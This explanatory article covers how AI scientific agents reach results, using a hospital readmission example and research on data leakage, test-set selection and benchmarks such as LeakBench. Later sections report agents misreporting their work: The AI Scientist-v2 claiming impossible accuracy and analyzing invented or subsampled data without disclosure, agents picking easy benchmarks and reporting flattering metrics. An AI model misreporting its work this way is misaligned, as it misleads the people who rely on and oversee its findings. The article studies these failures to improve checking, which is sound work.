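# Checking how an AI scientific agent reached a result, not only the result

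## Why can a good-looking result rest on a bad procedure?

An AI scientific agent is a language model that plans a data analysis, writes and runs the code, reads the output and reports a finding, with little or no help from a person. Some agents also write the paper. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) maps 45 such systems onto the stages of a data study, from acquiring the data to interpreting the model. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20 percent of quantitative social scientists, and 39 percent of economists, regularly used coding agents.

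Readers of an agent's paper see a result and a short account of how the agent got it. The full procedure is everything the agent did between the raw data and the reported result, including the attempts it dropped. That procedure can be invalid even when the result looks fine, and the easiest way to see how is to follow one study from the start.

### A small study, step by step

Suppose a hospital gives an agent a table of 10,000 past stays of heart-failure patients, about half of them followed by a return within a year, and asks for a model that predicts who will come back. The nurses already use a checklist for this. The agent in this example makes common mistakes. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), Michael Lones's guide for academic researchers, covers such mistakes in five stages of a project. The pitfalls in *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (2026) include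 duplicate rows, badly handled missing values and test data that influence training.

The agent loads the file and finds a column headed "returned", with a yes or a no in each row. Patients who died at home during the year never came back, so they are marked "no". If the agent uses the column without accounting for these deaths, its model will count them as good outcomes, and the final accuracy figure will still look normal.

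Next, the agent cleans the table, where many rows lack a blood value. It can drop those rows, which changes the group of patients that the result describes, or fill the gaps with an average. An average over all 10,000 rows includes a little information from the rows that will later be used to test the model. The table may also hold prescriptions from the months after discharge, which no doctor could have on the day the prediction is due. Using either that average or those prescriptions is a form of leakage, which means building a model with information that would not be available when the model is used.

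The agent then splits the rows into three sets. It trains the model on the training set and uses the validation set to compare versions of the model and adjust their settings. It uses the test set to measure the finished model. The test set must play no part in building or choosing the model, just as a final exam measures little if the student has practiced on the same questions. Some patients have more than one stay, so if the agent splits by stay instead of by patient, it can train the model on a person's March stay and test it on the same person's October stay. The score then rises because the model has already seen data from that person, which it won't have for new patients.

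A model fitted to data on which patients return to hospital will pick up any pattern that predicts a return. Some patients return by appointment, to have a pacemaker implanted. A model that has only learned to recognize the referral code for that operation will score well but be unable to predict relapse.

The agent's model is right for 74 percent of the test patients and the checklist for 71 percent. The three-point gap could be luck, so the agent computes a p-value. *The ASA Statement on p values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a data summary at least as extreme as the observed one. Here, a p-value of 0.01 would mean that if the model and the checklist were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one test set in a hundred.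 Researchers conventionally call a value of 0.05 or less significant. But a gap can be significant even when the comparison is unfair. For example, the agent may have tuned its own model for hours and left the checklist at a cut-off meant for a different hospital.

Suppose the agent has fitted forty models and reports a test score of 74 percent for one of them. That score is a fair estimate of the model's performance if the agent chose the model by validation score and used the test set only once. If it instead scored all forty on the test set and reported the best, which is called selection on the test set, part of the 74 percent is luck.

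Last, the agent writes the paper. It will probably state that it trained, tuned and tested on three separate sets, because such papers usually do, whether or not this study did. It leaves out the other thirty-nine models. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes a cruder, real case. In a test, The AI Scientist-v2, a 2025 system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, reported 95 and even 100 percent accuracy on data with deliberately added noise that made such scores impossible. The system had apparently sometimes analyzed made-up data while naming the original dataset in its paper. The testers could spot the impossible scores because they had added the noise themselves. The hospital has no such limit to compare its result with, and 74 percent is believable.

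### Why correct arithmetic is not enough

Gunsilius and colleagues show that a correctly computed p-value can mislead when an agent chooses its analysis after seeing the data. If the analysis is fixed beforehand, a valid test satisfies Pr(p ≤ α) ≤ α whenever there is no real effect, so a threshold of α = 0.05 gives false alarms at most 5 percent of the time. But an agent usually looks at the data first. The relevant probability is then Pr(p ≤ α | the agent chose this analysis), which can exceed α.

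Gunsilius and colleagues give the example of a minimum wage study. The agent considers teenagers and adults, sees a larger change in employment among teenagers, and reports the test for teenagers. The test would have been valid if the researcher had named teenagers in advance. The code is right and the description is honest, but the p-value overstates the evidence because the agent used the same data to choose the group and to test it. Gunsilius and colleagues stress that this can happen without a deliberate search for a favorable result. Wasserstein and Lazar write that nobody can draw a valid conclusion from a p-value without knowing at least how many analyses the researcher ran, which ones, and how the researcher chose which to report.

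A reader therefore needs facts about the procedure, and re-execution, which means running the same code on the same data, does not supply them. At the hospital, it would return 74 percent again, with the dead patients still in the "no" column and the returning patients still on both sides of the split. Replication, which means testing the same claim with new data or an independent procedure, can expose the error, but testing it on next year's patients would take a year.

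Checking the execution log is quicker. The software that runs the agent writes this log, recording each command, output and message. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes each entry as containing the agent's action, the resulting output and the notes the model wrote at that point. The log does not depend on the agent's later account of its work, so if the agent scored forty models on the test set, the log contains all forty scores.

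### Four combinations

Whether the agent's model will beat the checklist on future patients of this hospital is a separate question from whether the procedure was sound.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Sound procedure | The agent chose on the validation set and opened the test set once. The model does beat the checklist. | The agent worked in the same way, but an unusual batch of test patients favored the model. |
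| Unsound procedure | The agent kept the best of forty test scores. The model happens to beat the checklist anyway. | The agent kept the best of forty test scores. The lead vanishes with new patients. |

Sound scientific procedures have always produced some false claims. Statisticians can bound the rate of these errors in advance, and replication gradually eliminates them. It is harder to explain what is wrong with a true claim from an unsound procedure. If the model really is better, why should the hospital care how the agent reached that conclusion?

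One answer is that the success may not carry over to other settings. A model that relies on the pacemaker code will fail at a hospital that does not use the code, and no one at the first hospital could have predicted the failure from the score. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about agents in general, arguing that the process behind a result determines whether failures are predictable and whether anyone can trust the system outside the test conditions. Shi and colleagues mention an agent on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, that had to predict from small training runs how a model would perform with more computing power. The agent predicted the scaling law without training models at different scales. Perhaps it guessed well from what such laws usually look like, but that kind of guess is unreliable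 where the usual pattern does not hold.

A good-looking result can also rest on a bad procedure because sound and faulty procedures can produce the same paper, and an outside reader cannot tell which one was used. *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (2026) describes two runs of an agent that compare two companies by different routes and end in an identical report. Assessing the report alone cannot distinguish the runs, though a clean log does not show that the report is good either. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) gives a simpler example. An agent runs a valid database query but misunderstands which field the question was about, and sometimes the wrong field still yields the right answer.

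If an agent gets 95 out of 100 problems with known answers right, that record is a good reason to believe its answer to another problem from the same set, whatever procedure it used. But research problems come from a different set, since nobody has the answers yet, and Ríos-García and colleagues argue that task scores do not predict behavior on new problems. The record may also overstate how well the agent solves problems. In one setting tested in Luo and Peng's *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026), agents scored 19 to 26 percentage points higher when a source within reach held the correct answer than when the same source held a wrong one, so some of their success came from the source and not from solving the problem.

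### Proofs, programs and estimates

Some results avoid this problem. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a formal proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that is checked exhaustively, in practice by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language built for such checking.

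A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on four grounds in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis. Dozens of people found that the code compiles. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, some written by third parties and in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check that found no errors and has published the scripts so that anyone can repeat it.

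None of the four grounds concerns how Claude and Alpöge arrived at the proof. The proof would be just as good if they had thrown away a million failed attempts before finding it, but a regression picked from a million for its p-value would be worthless. Likewise, rerunning the checker on a proof tests the theorem, while rerunning the hospital's code tests only whether the code gives the same number twice.

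Lean guarantees only the statement it checked, and a person still has to confirm that this is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who work with Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is trivially false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero. It also reports that of 290 results OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem. This worry is small for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and experts have carefully vetted it.

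Empirical claims always remain open to retraction. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) observes that once a checker has accepted a theorem, no later discovery can retract it as long as its assumptions stay fixed, whereas new objections can defeat a research argument. In the hospital study, a computer can certify that 74 is more than 71, and that remains true after someone discovers that the same patients were on both sides of the data split, but the discovery defeats the claim that the model is better.

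*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways of checking a result on a ladder of eight rungs, ordered by how hard it is for a system to pass the check without being right. Proof assistants such as Lean are at the top, and a model's opinion of its own work is at the bottom. Executable tests and data held back from the model are on the second rung from the top, and Ding and colleagues note that even there a correct number can come from a wrong mechanism. The hospital's test set would belong on that rung if somebody else kept it, but once the agent holds the file and can score against it forty times, the check is no longer independent. Effect estimates are even harder to check, because nobody can ever look up the true effect of a minimum wage, whereas next year's patients will eventually show how accurate the hospital's model is.

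Success at programming is a poor guide to success at data analysis. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, point out that a coding agent can run each program against tests, so every round eliminates wrong candidates. An agent that tries more exclusions and statistical models on one fixed dataset eliminates very little and mostly produces more plausible explanations. Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals. One agent found a significant link between vitamin D and depression and the other found none, though both made defensible choices.

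*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) uses Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how someone discovers an idea and how others justify it. Mo recalls that the chemist Kekulé claimed to have found the structure of benzene in a dream, which did not count against the structure. An opaque origin is equally harmless for a proof. In fields without proofs, Mo argues, an observable workflow has to provide the justification. This applies even more strongly to a p-value, because its meaning depends partly on the search that led to the analysis.

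### What agents change

Human analysts also make all the mistakes seen in the hospital study, and did so long before agents existed. The biggest change with agents is how little effort each attempt takes. Fa and Culjak note that human time and expertise used to limit how many plausible analyses anyone could produce. A doctoral student might try five models in a week and remember all of them, while an agent can try thousands overnight.

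*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) warns that agents may produce claims faster than scientists can check them, so that only a small fraction can get human attention. Checking is also slow. According to *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), independent evaluators of The AI Scientist, the predecessor of the system with the impossible accuracy, spent hours tracing code and logs to work out what it had optimized, which took nearly as much effort as doing the research themselves. Mo argues that science copes with opaque human reasoning because colleagues can question a researcher, who has a reputation to lose. An agent has no reputation to lose, and its explanations may not match what it did.

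However, Shi and colleagues call agents the first researchers whose whole working process is on record. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests storing the full traces, intermediate data and code, at least for a time, so that others can search them for faults. Agents can also be tested for consistency. Gunsilius and colleagues reset an agent, give it a different sample of the data and check whether it chooses the same analysis again. This experiment is impossible with people, because a human economist would remember the first dataset.

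The agent's log is nearly complete, with everything the model wrote and ran, but it leaves out the computation inside the model that led to each choice. A single log also doesn't show what the researcher did between runs, such as selecting a result by restarting the agent with new instructions until they liked the answer. Logs also help only people who have access to them. Of the 24 runnable research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83 percent had released their code, but only 38 percent had released the execution traces or the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) that others need to reproduce a run.

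## How does leakage get into an agent's analysis?

Leakage could get into the hospital study in at least three ways: through the average over all 10,000 rows, the prescriptions from after discharge, and the patients with stays on both sides of the split. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have collected cases of leakage in published papers. Their original survey covered 294 affected papers in 17 fields, according to *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026). By May 2024, the list on their website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they say they suspect this count is still a vast underestimate, because researchers who look for leakage systematically often find it in most of the papers they sample. One 2023 review in law, for example, found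 it in 156 of 171 papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy, which predates today's agents, sorts eight types of leakage into three groups. The first group covers failures to separate training and test data: having no test set, preprocessing both sets together, selecting features (the columns a model uses to make its prediction) on both sets together, and leaving duplicates across the split. The second group has one type, using features the model should not have, such as a stand-in for the answer. In the third group, the test set does not match the scientific claim because it comes from the wrong period, depends on the training data or is a biased sample.

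### What the main kinds look like

The simplest mistake is to test a model on the same data it was trained on. Princeton University lists a 2001 review of 15 papers on family relations, none of which had a separate test set. An agent can make a less obvious version of this mistake. In one case from *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a coding agent used the validation set both to choose its model and to produce the final score, and its report left out a warning about this. Three auditing agents missed the omission.

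Preprocessing can leak test data into training when the analyst prepares the whole table before splitting it into training and test sets. Suppose only a few patients in a table have the outcome of interest. A common remedy, oversampling, creates artificial patients by blending real ones who resemble each other. If the analyst does this before the split, an artificial patient in the training set can be a near copy of a real one in the test set. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* cites a demonstration on birth data in which this mistake inflated the test accuracy.

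Related rows can leak information between training and test sets even if no two are identical. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes a model that predicts how soon programmers will remove a line of code. The model is scored by concordance, roughly the share of pairs it puts in the right order. Concordance was 0.83 when the researchers split the lines by file, about 0.75 when they split by commit (a batch of changes saved together), and 0.72 when they trained on earlier lines and tested on later ones. Lines from the same commit tend to be kept or removed together, and splitting by file puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. The researchers became suspicious when a first version of their model scored far better than they could explain from what else they knew about the data.

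Future information is anything recorded after the prediction is due. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for finding leaks in biomedical models, gives the example of a later laboratory measurement used as a predictor. A random split of data collected over several years can also leak, because the model trains on later years and predicts earlier ones.

Leakage can come from a column that stands in for the answer because its values result from the outcome. In health records, this may be a billing code, procedure or drug that follows from the diagnosis. A model that predicts diabetes from insulin prescriptions will score very well, but doctors have already diagnosed the patients it identifies.

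Leaks like these can change the conclusion of a whole line of research. Kapoor and Narayanan reexamined four papers from leading political science journals that compared how well complex machine-learning models and logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, predict civil wars. One paper filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two incorrectly reused a dataset that was already filled in, and one used stand-ins for the outcome. After correction, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four. According to Princeton University, readers could not have caught any of these errors from the papers alone.

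### Prediction from pure noise

scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls*, part of the documentation for a popular Python machine learning library, uses a small example to show how much a leak can inflate accuracy. The dataset has 200 rows, each with 10,000 random numbers and a yes-or-no label chosen by coin toss. No column has any real connection with the label, so a model tested without leakage should be right about 50 percent of the time.

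Suppose an analyst chooses the 25 columns that best match the labels across all 200 rows, and only then splits the table, trains a model on 150 rows and tests it on the other 50. The model gets 38 of the 50 test rows right, or 76 percent. Guessing would get between 18 and 32 right about 95 percent of the time. Accuracy falls to 50 percent if the analyst splits the table first and chooses the 25 columns using only the training rows.

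The extra 26 points come from the number of columns. In any one column, the "yes" rows and the "no" rows have slightly different averages by chance. With about 100 rows in each group, this gap has a standard deviation of √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.14, measured in units of the column's own spread. A gap at least three times that size, about 0.42, occurs in roughly 0.27 percent of columns, or about 27 of 10,000. Nearly all of the 25 selected columns therefore have gaps of 0.42 or more. Since the analyst found these gaps in all 200 rows, they tend to be present in the 50 test rows too, so what the model learned from the training rows also works on the test rows, but the gaps would disappear in new data.

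Cross-validation does not prevent leakage if the analyst first selects features using all the data. In cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into several parts, called folds, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats until each fold has served as the test. The average score is usually more reliable than the score from a single split. In a classroom exercise from *Hands-on training about overfitting*, however, logistic regression reached a cross-validated accuracy of about 80 percent on shuffled labels after students had selected features using all the data. Always guessing the more common label would have given 60 percent, and the same model with all the features got 62 percent. In a separate example from scikit-learn, repeating the selection inside each fold gives an average accuracy of 43 percent, and the apparent skill disappears.

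Leakage is hard to spot in an agent's code because the right and wrong programs contain almost the same commands in a different order, and both run without an error message.

Most leaks add much less than 26 points. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) compared leaky and clean versions of the same analysis 600 times, on eight datasets with three types of model. The measure was AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 50 percent and a perfect ranking gives 100. Selecting features using all the data added 1.93 points on average, and copying a fifth of the test rows into the training set added 1.52. Using the whole table to rescale columns or fill gaps with medians changed almost nothing.

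The largest effect, 2.42 points, came from target encoding, which replaces a category such as a postal code with the average outcome of the rows in it. If the analyst computes that average before splitting the data, a test row's own outcome makes up about 1/c of its new value, where c is the number of rows in the category. Sharma used a random category, so any gain was false. The gain was 5.87 points with about two rows per category and 0.61 with fifty.

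It therefore matters most whether a step uses the answers of the test rows, or the test rows themselves. By this measure, the hospital agent's average over all rows was probably a small fault. But the civil war papers show that not every way of filling gaps is safe. A median ignores the outcome, whereas more elaborate methods can guess a missing value from all the other columns, possibly including the outcome. Sharma also left out future information, shared patients and stand-ins for the answer, and expects that real cases of this kind can be far worse.

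### LeakBench

The most detailed test of agents so far, *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), examines leakage of future information. Agents received records of hospital admissions and had to build a model that predicts whether the patient will die in the hospital. The test used three datasets: an artificial one, in which about 8 percent of patients die; MIMIC-IV, with 430,731 real admissions to one medical center and a death rate of 2 percent; and 1.79 million admissions to 12 Chinese hospitals, with a death rate of 0.52 percent. The prediction is due at admission, or 24 hours later for MIMIC-IV, but the tables also contain columns that staff could only have filled in afterward, such as length of stay, procedures, and complications that the patient did not have on arrival.

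The audit is an ordinary program with six checks. Two are fatal if the agent fails them: no patient may appear in both training and test data, and the model may not use a column from after the prediction time. For the second check, each column has a label showing whether its value was available in time. If an agent builds a new column from others, the new one counts as available only if all its sources were, and a column with no declared source counts as unavailable. The program then refits the same model without the forbidden columns to measure how much of the score came from them.

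The other four checks concern whether the predicted risks match the actual death rates (calibration), whether the agent reports each hospital's results separately, how it handles patients whose diagnosis codes are new to the model, and whether acting on the predictions would do more good than treating everyone or no one.

Bao and colleagues first ran the audit on simple reference agents with fixed strategies. The scores below are from the artificial data and give the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes precision over all levels of recall. Recall is the share of deaths that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged patients who die.

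| Reference agent | Apparent AUPRC | AUPRC without leaks | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.45 | 0.27 | Fails on leakage, calibration and separate hospitals |
| Naive, with extra weight on deaths | 0.42 | 0.25 | Fails on the same three |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.33 | Passes |
| Hand-built expert model | 0.25 | 0.25 | Passes |
| Pooled over hospitals | 0.25 | 0.25 | Fails only on separate hospitals |

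The naive agent ranks first by apparent score. Without the leaks, it scores below logistic regression, so a hospital that trusted the ranking would have picked a worse model than one it already had.

The agents with the best scores fail because the forbidden columns are among the best predictors, and the score does not distinguish them from permitted ones. Bao and colleagues showed this with a procedure that uses no language model. It starts with no columns and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the validation score. It picked every leaking column in all ten runs. Maximizing AUPRC instead of AUROC did not help, and the first leaking column was still added at about the third step.

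Once the audit has removed the leaks, AUPRC shows their effect far more clearly than AUROC does. On MIMIC-IV the leaks added 0.38 to AUPRC and only 0.07 to AUROC, because deaths are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 admissions end in death, and a clean model flags 100 of the deaths along with 5 percent of the 9,800 survivors. That makes 490 false alarms, so the precision is 100/590, or 17 percent. If a leaking column cuts the false alarms to 1 percent of survivors, only 98 remain and the precision rises to 100/198, or 51 percent. AUROC changes much less because it compares each death with all the survivors. A patient right at the cutoff used to rank above 95 percent of them and now ranks above 99 percent, a gain of only four points. Someone who looks only at AUROC may therefore see a modest improvement and have no reason to investigate.

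### When language models choose the columns

Bao and colleagues then tested language models that inspected the data with Python and chose the columns themselves. In the first condition, they told the agent to maximize AUROC but didn't specify when the prediction would be made. In the second, they told it to predict at admission and use no later information.

In August 2026, agents built on two older models, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o, each used leaking columns in all ten runs without the explicit rule. With the rule, DeepSeek V3 still leaked in nine runs and GPT-4o in four. Adding a warning that an audit would follow reduced these counts to five and zero. In September, two newer models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra, also each leaked in all ten runs without the rule, but in none with it. Claude Fable 5.1 did not leak in either condition, though Bao and colleagues tested it in a chat rather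 than in the same automated setup.

The first condition may not show a mistake by the agent. Nobody had said when the doctors would use the model, and length of stay might be a legitimate variable in a retrospective study of hospital deaths. Bao and colleagues accept much of this point and blame the incomplete objective, without attributing any intent to the agents. Still, a careful statistician would have asked about the timing or at least stated an assumption. With the newer models, one sentence about the prediction time was enough to stop the leaks, which is encouraging. But ten runs on artificial data cannot rule out a substantial failure rate. Even an agent that leaks 31 percent of the time would produce no leaks in about one of every forty sets of ten runs.

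The column names may also have helped. When Bao and colleagues gave the leaking columns harmless names, such as "severity index" for length of stay, a filter based on a list of forbidden names went from catching every leak to catching none. The audit still caught them all, because it traces a column's origin and ignores its name. A small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, leaked in three of five runs with the original names and in all five usable runs with opaque or misleading ones. That is too few runs to prove much, but real datasets often have opaque column names like "f_07".

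### Leakage and having seen the answer

All the leaks so far are faults in the analysis an agent produces. A separate problem arises when researchers test agents on old tasks, because the agent may have access to the solution. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, distinguish two ways this can happen. The language model may have read the winning solution in training, which researchers call contamination, or the agent may find it while working, through a web search or a library of past solutions.

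An agent that copies a winning solution can still submit a valid analysis. Its code may split the data correctly and use no forbidden column, and its model may then work as well as its score suggests. If the solution contains leakage, the model will perform worse in use than it scored, even if the agent worked everything out for itself. For a hospital with a new research question, contamination matters mainly because it inflates the agent's track record, whereas leakage makes the finding itself unreliable.

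An agent can get much of its benchmark score from answers it has already seen. In *DSGym* (2026), researchers withheld the data files from agents on three sets of data analysis questions. The average score dropped by 40.5 percent on one set, 44.4 percent on another and 86.8 percent on the third, so on the first two sets the agents kept more than half of their performance without seeing the data. They may have remembered the answers, but they could also have guessed some from general knowledge, such as the link between smoking and lung disease.

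Blocking the exact task does not rule out leakage, because a related task can reveal its solution. Jin and colleagues mention two competitions in the same mathematics series, where a winning entry in the second reused code from the winner of the first. An agent tested on the first could therefore learn its solution from the second. Their benchmark lets agents learn only from competitions that the test task cannot have influenced. MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 machine-learning competitions, has paused new entries to its leaderboard partly because of such concerns.

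Some benchmarks try to catch such copying. *ScienceAgentBench* (2024) describes early agents that took shortcuts, and it changed its tasks so that an agent fails if it recites memorized code or reports the test labels. *NatureBench* (2026), a set of tasks from published papers, turns off web search and uses a judge to throw out invalid submissions. On a few of its tasks, an agent can still read part of the answer from the input data.

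### Which controls work, and what they miss

The strongest protection against tuning on the test data is to keep the agent from accessing it. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a separate agent holds the test set and computes the score with the benchmark's own code, so the agent under test can neither train on those rows nor change how the score is computed. But restricting access to the test set doesn't prevent leakage from future information. LeakBench also kept its final test set from the agent, yet the leaky models did well on it because both the training and test tables included the length of stay.

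Splitting by person or by date deals with related rows. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise researchers to decide first what will be new when the model goes into use, and to split by that. If the model will be used on new patients, they should split by patient, and if it will be used at a new hospital, they should keep whole hospitals out of the training data. Repeating a wrong split a hundred times makes the estimate more stable but does not correct it.

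Splitting the data correctly often shows how little of it there is. Baygin and colleagues point out that 600 recordings of brain activity from 30 people count as 30 cases if the claim is about new people. At 80 percent accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 600 independent cases and 7.3 with 30, so a three-point lead like the one in the hospital study would be very weak evidence of a real difference. A stricter split can also measure something other than what the researcher wanted to know. In the study of code lines, keeping whole projects out of the training data gave the lowest scores, but those scores measure how the model does on unfamiliar projects, which was not its intended use. Splitting by person or date doesn't remove a stand-in for the answer, such as a billing code, because new patients' records contain it too.

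Refitting every step inside each fold would have prevented the false accuracy in the random-number example. Libraries such as scikit-learn offer a "pipeline" that bundles the preparation steps with the model and fits them on the training part only. If the agent also has to choose among models, Baygin and colleagues recommend nested cross-validation, in which an inner round of folds picks the model and an outer round scores it. With forty candidates and five folds at both levels, this takes 5 × (5 × 40 + 1) = 1,005 fits, which an agent can easily run, though a person would find it tedious. However, a pipeline only covers the steps inside it. If the agent plots the whole table first, notices a pattern and then writes a pipeline around it, the test rows have already influenced the analysis.

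Shuffling the labels, as in the classroom exercise, is an easy extra test for leakage. The checker shuffles the outcomes, reruns the entire procedure and looks for a score above chance. This catches feature selection that used all the data, including the test set. It will usually miss variables that stand in for the outcome or contain future information, because shuffling also breaks their connection with the outcome, and the score falls to chance despite the leak.

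A very high score is an unreliable sign of leakage. *EDM-ARS* (2026) describes an agent system for education research that flags any model with an AUROC above 0.95 for review. In LeakBench, the leaky models built by small language models scored between 0.80 and 0.86, so this threshold would have missed all of them. It would also have flagged several of Sharma's leak-free analyses, including one of breast cancer data with an AUROC of 0.985.

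The same education system has a better safeguard that rejects a study if any predictor comes from a later round of the survey than it should. This is similar to LeakBench's availability check, and both depend on correct records of when each value became known. In LeakBench, removing the flagged columns and refitting the model eliminated the leaks without further help from a language model. However, no independent clinicians have yet confirmed the availability labels for the real hospital data. LeakBench's check also relies on the agent's declaration of where a new column came from, so a false declaration can get through, and it does not cover preprocessing mistakes in the agent's own code. Someone has to read or run the code to find those mistakes.

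## Do agents report the best of many tries?

An agent that avoids leakage can still report too high a score by picking the best of forty test scores, as the hospital's agent may have done. The amount that luck adds to the score depends on the number of attempts, how similar they are and the size of the test set.

### How much of the best score is luck

Suppose a model is right on 80 percent of all possible cases, and the agent tests it on 1,000 of them. The score will rarely be exactly 80 percent, because some test sets happen to be easier for the model than others. The standard error, which is the typical size of this deviation, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013, or about 1.3 percentage points. A single score is about as likely to be too low as too high, and the scores from many such test sets would average out to 80 percent.

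The best of several scores is too high on average, because picking the maximum favors lucky attempts. If k attempts are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score exceeds the true accuracy by about c standard errors, where c is the average maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Attempts (k) | c | Average best score when every model's true accuracy is 80% |
|---|---|---|
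| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 81.1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 81.9% |
| 40 | 2.16 | 82.7% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 83.2% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 84.1% |

Reporting the best of many attempts inflates the score, and much of the inflation comes from the first ten attempts. A larger test set reduces it. With 10,000 items, the standard error falls to 0.4 points, and the best of 100 attempts looks only one point better than it is.

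Suppose all forty of the hospital models are right for 71 percent of patients, no better than the nurses' checklist. If the agent scores them on 1,000 test patients, each score has a standard error of 1.4 points, and the highest score will be about 74 percent on average. The whole three-point lead over the checklist could come from picking the model with the highest score.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An agent that changes one setting at a time produces models that get mostly the same test cases right, so an easy test set raises all their scores together. Only the part of the error that differs between attempts inflates the best score. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). For 100 attempts, it falls from 3.2 points to 2.2 at ρ = 0.5 and to 1.0 at ρ = 0.9. If two models are each 80 percent accurate, the number of test cases out of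 1,000 that one gets right and the other gets wrong is about 320 when the models are unrelated and 32 when ρ = 0.9.

Attempts also differ in true quality, which is the reason for searching. Suppose the true accuracies of 100 attempts spread around 80 percent with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the same as the noise. The best score will then be about 84.5 percent on average, and the model with that score will have a true accuracy of about 82.2 percent. The search has found a better model, but the model's score is a little over two points too high.

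### Four tests of two 2025 systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether agents choose their results in this way. They used Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, two open-source systems that can go from a research question to a finished paper without human help. They invented a task so that the systems could not rely on remembered answers. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colors, and a hidden rule determines whether the row is accepted or rejected. A rule might require an even number of squares and a red symbol in fourth place. The system has to build a model that learns the rule from labeled examples.

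Luo and colleagues tested how two systems choose benchmarks. They made twenty datasets of rising difficulty, gave them random five-letter names to hide the order, and asked each system to choose four. Beside each name they listed a best previous score, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82 percent of these it took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were. The AI Scientist-v2 favored easy datasets, taking 47 percent of its choices from the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18 percent when Luo and colleagues left out the previous scores. Both systems chose before running any experiments, so the test could not show whether a system would drop a dataset on which its method had done badly.

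Luo and colleagues also tested whether agents used the test labels in training. They flipped 20 or 30 percent of the labels, so that even a model that has learned the rule perfectly will agree with only 80 or 70 percent of them. Agent Laboratory exceeded this ceiling in one of twenty runs, with 71 percent against 70. The code from that run showed that the agent had tested on only part of the data, and a smaller sample makes it more likely to exceed the ceiling by a point by chance. In a different run, the agent created its own dataset, to save time according to the log. Neither run's paper disclosed these changes to the data. The AI Scientist-v2, whose impossible scores on noisy data were described earlier, exceeded the ceiling in five of twenty runs. Luo and colleagues again found subsampled or invented data, which the papers did not always disclose.

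Luo and colleagues conclude that neither system peeked at the test data. The ceiling is good for detecting a model that has trained on test labels, but it is too coarse to detect reporting the best of many attempts. With their 10,000-item test set, choosing the best of 100 attempts would raise the score by only about a point, which would still leave a mediocre model below the ceiling.

A system might also report whichever measure makes it look best. Luo and colleagues therefore invented two equally reasonable measures. Shape-weighted accuracy is Σ wᵢ·rᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ is the number of different shapes in item i, and rᵢ is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. Color-weighted accuracy uses the number of different colors instead. They could push one measure three to five points below the other by flipping test labels only among items with all four shapes, or only among items with all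 four colors.

The measures Agent Laboratory reported depended on which one the instructions listed first. When they listed shape-weighted accuracy first, it reported only that measure in all twenty runs, including the ten in which color-weighted accuracy would have made its results look better. When they listed color-weighted accuracy first, it reported both measures in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist-v2 reported both in 22 of its 40 runs and neither in 16, where it substituted measures such as training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but a reader would assume the measures were chosen for a reason.

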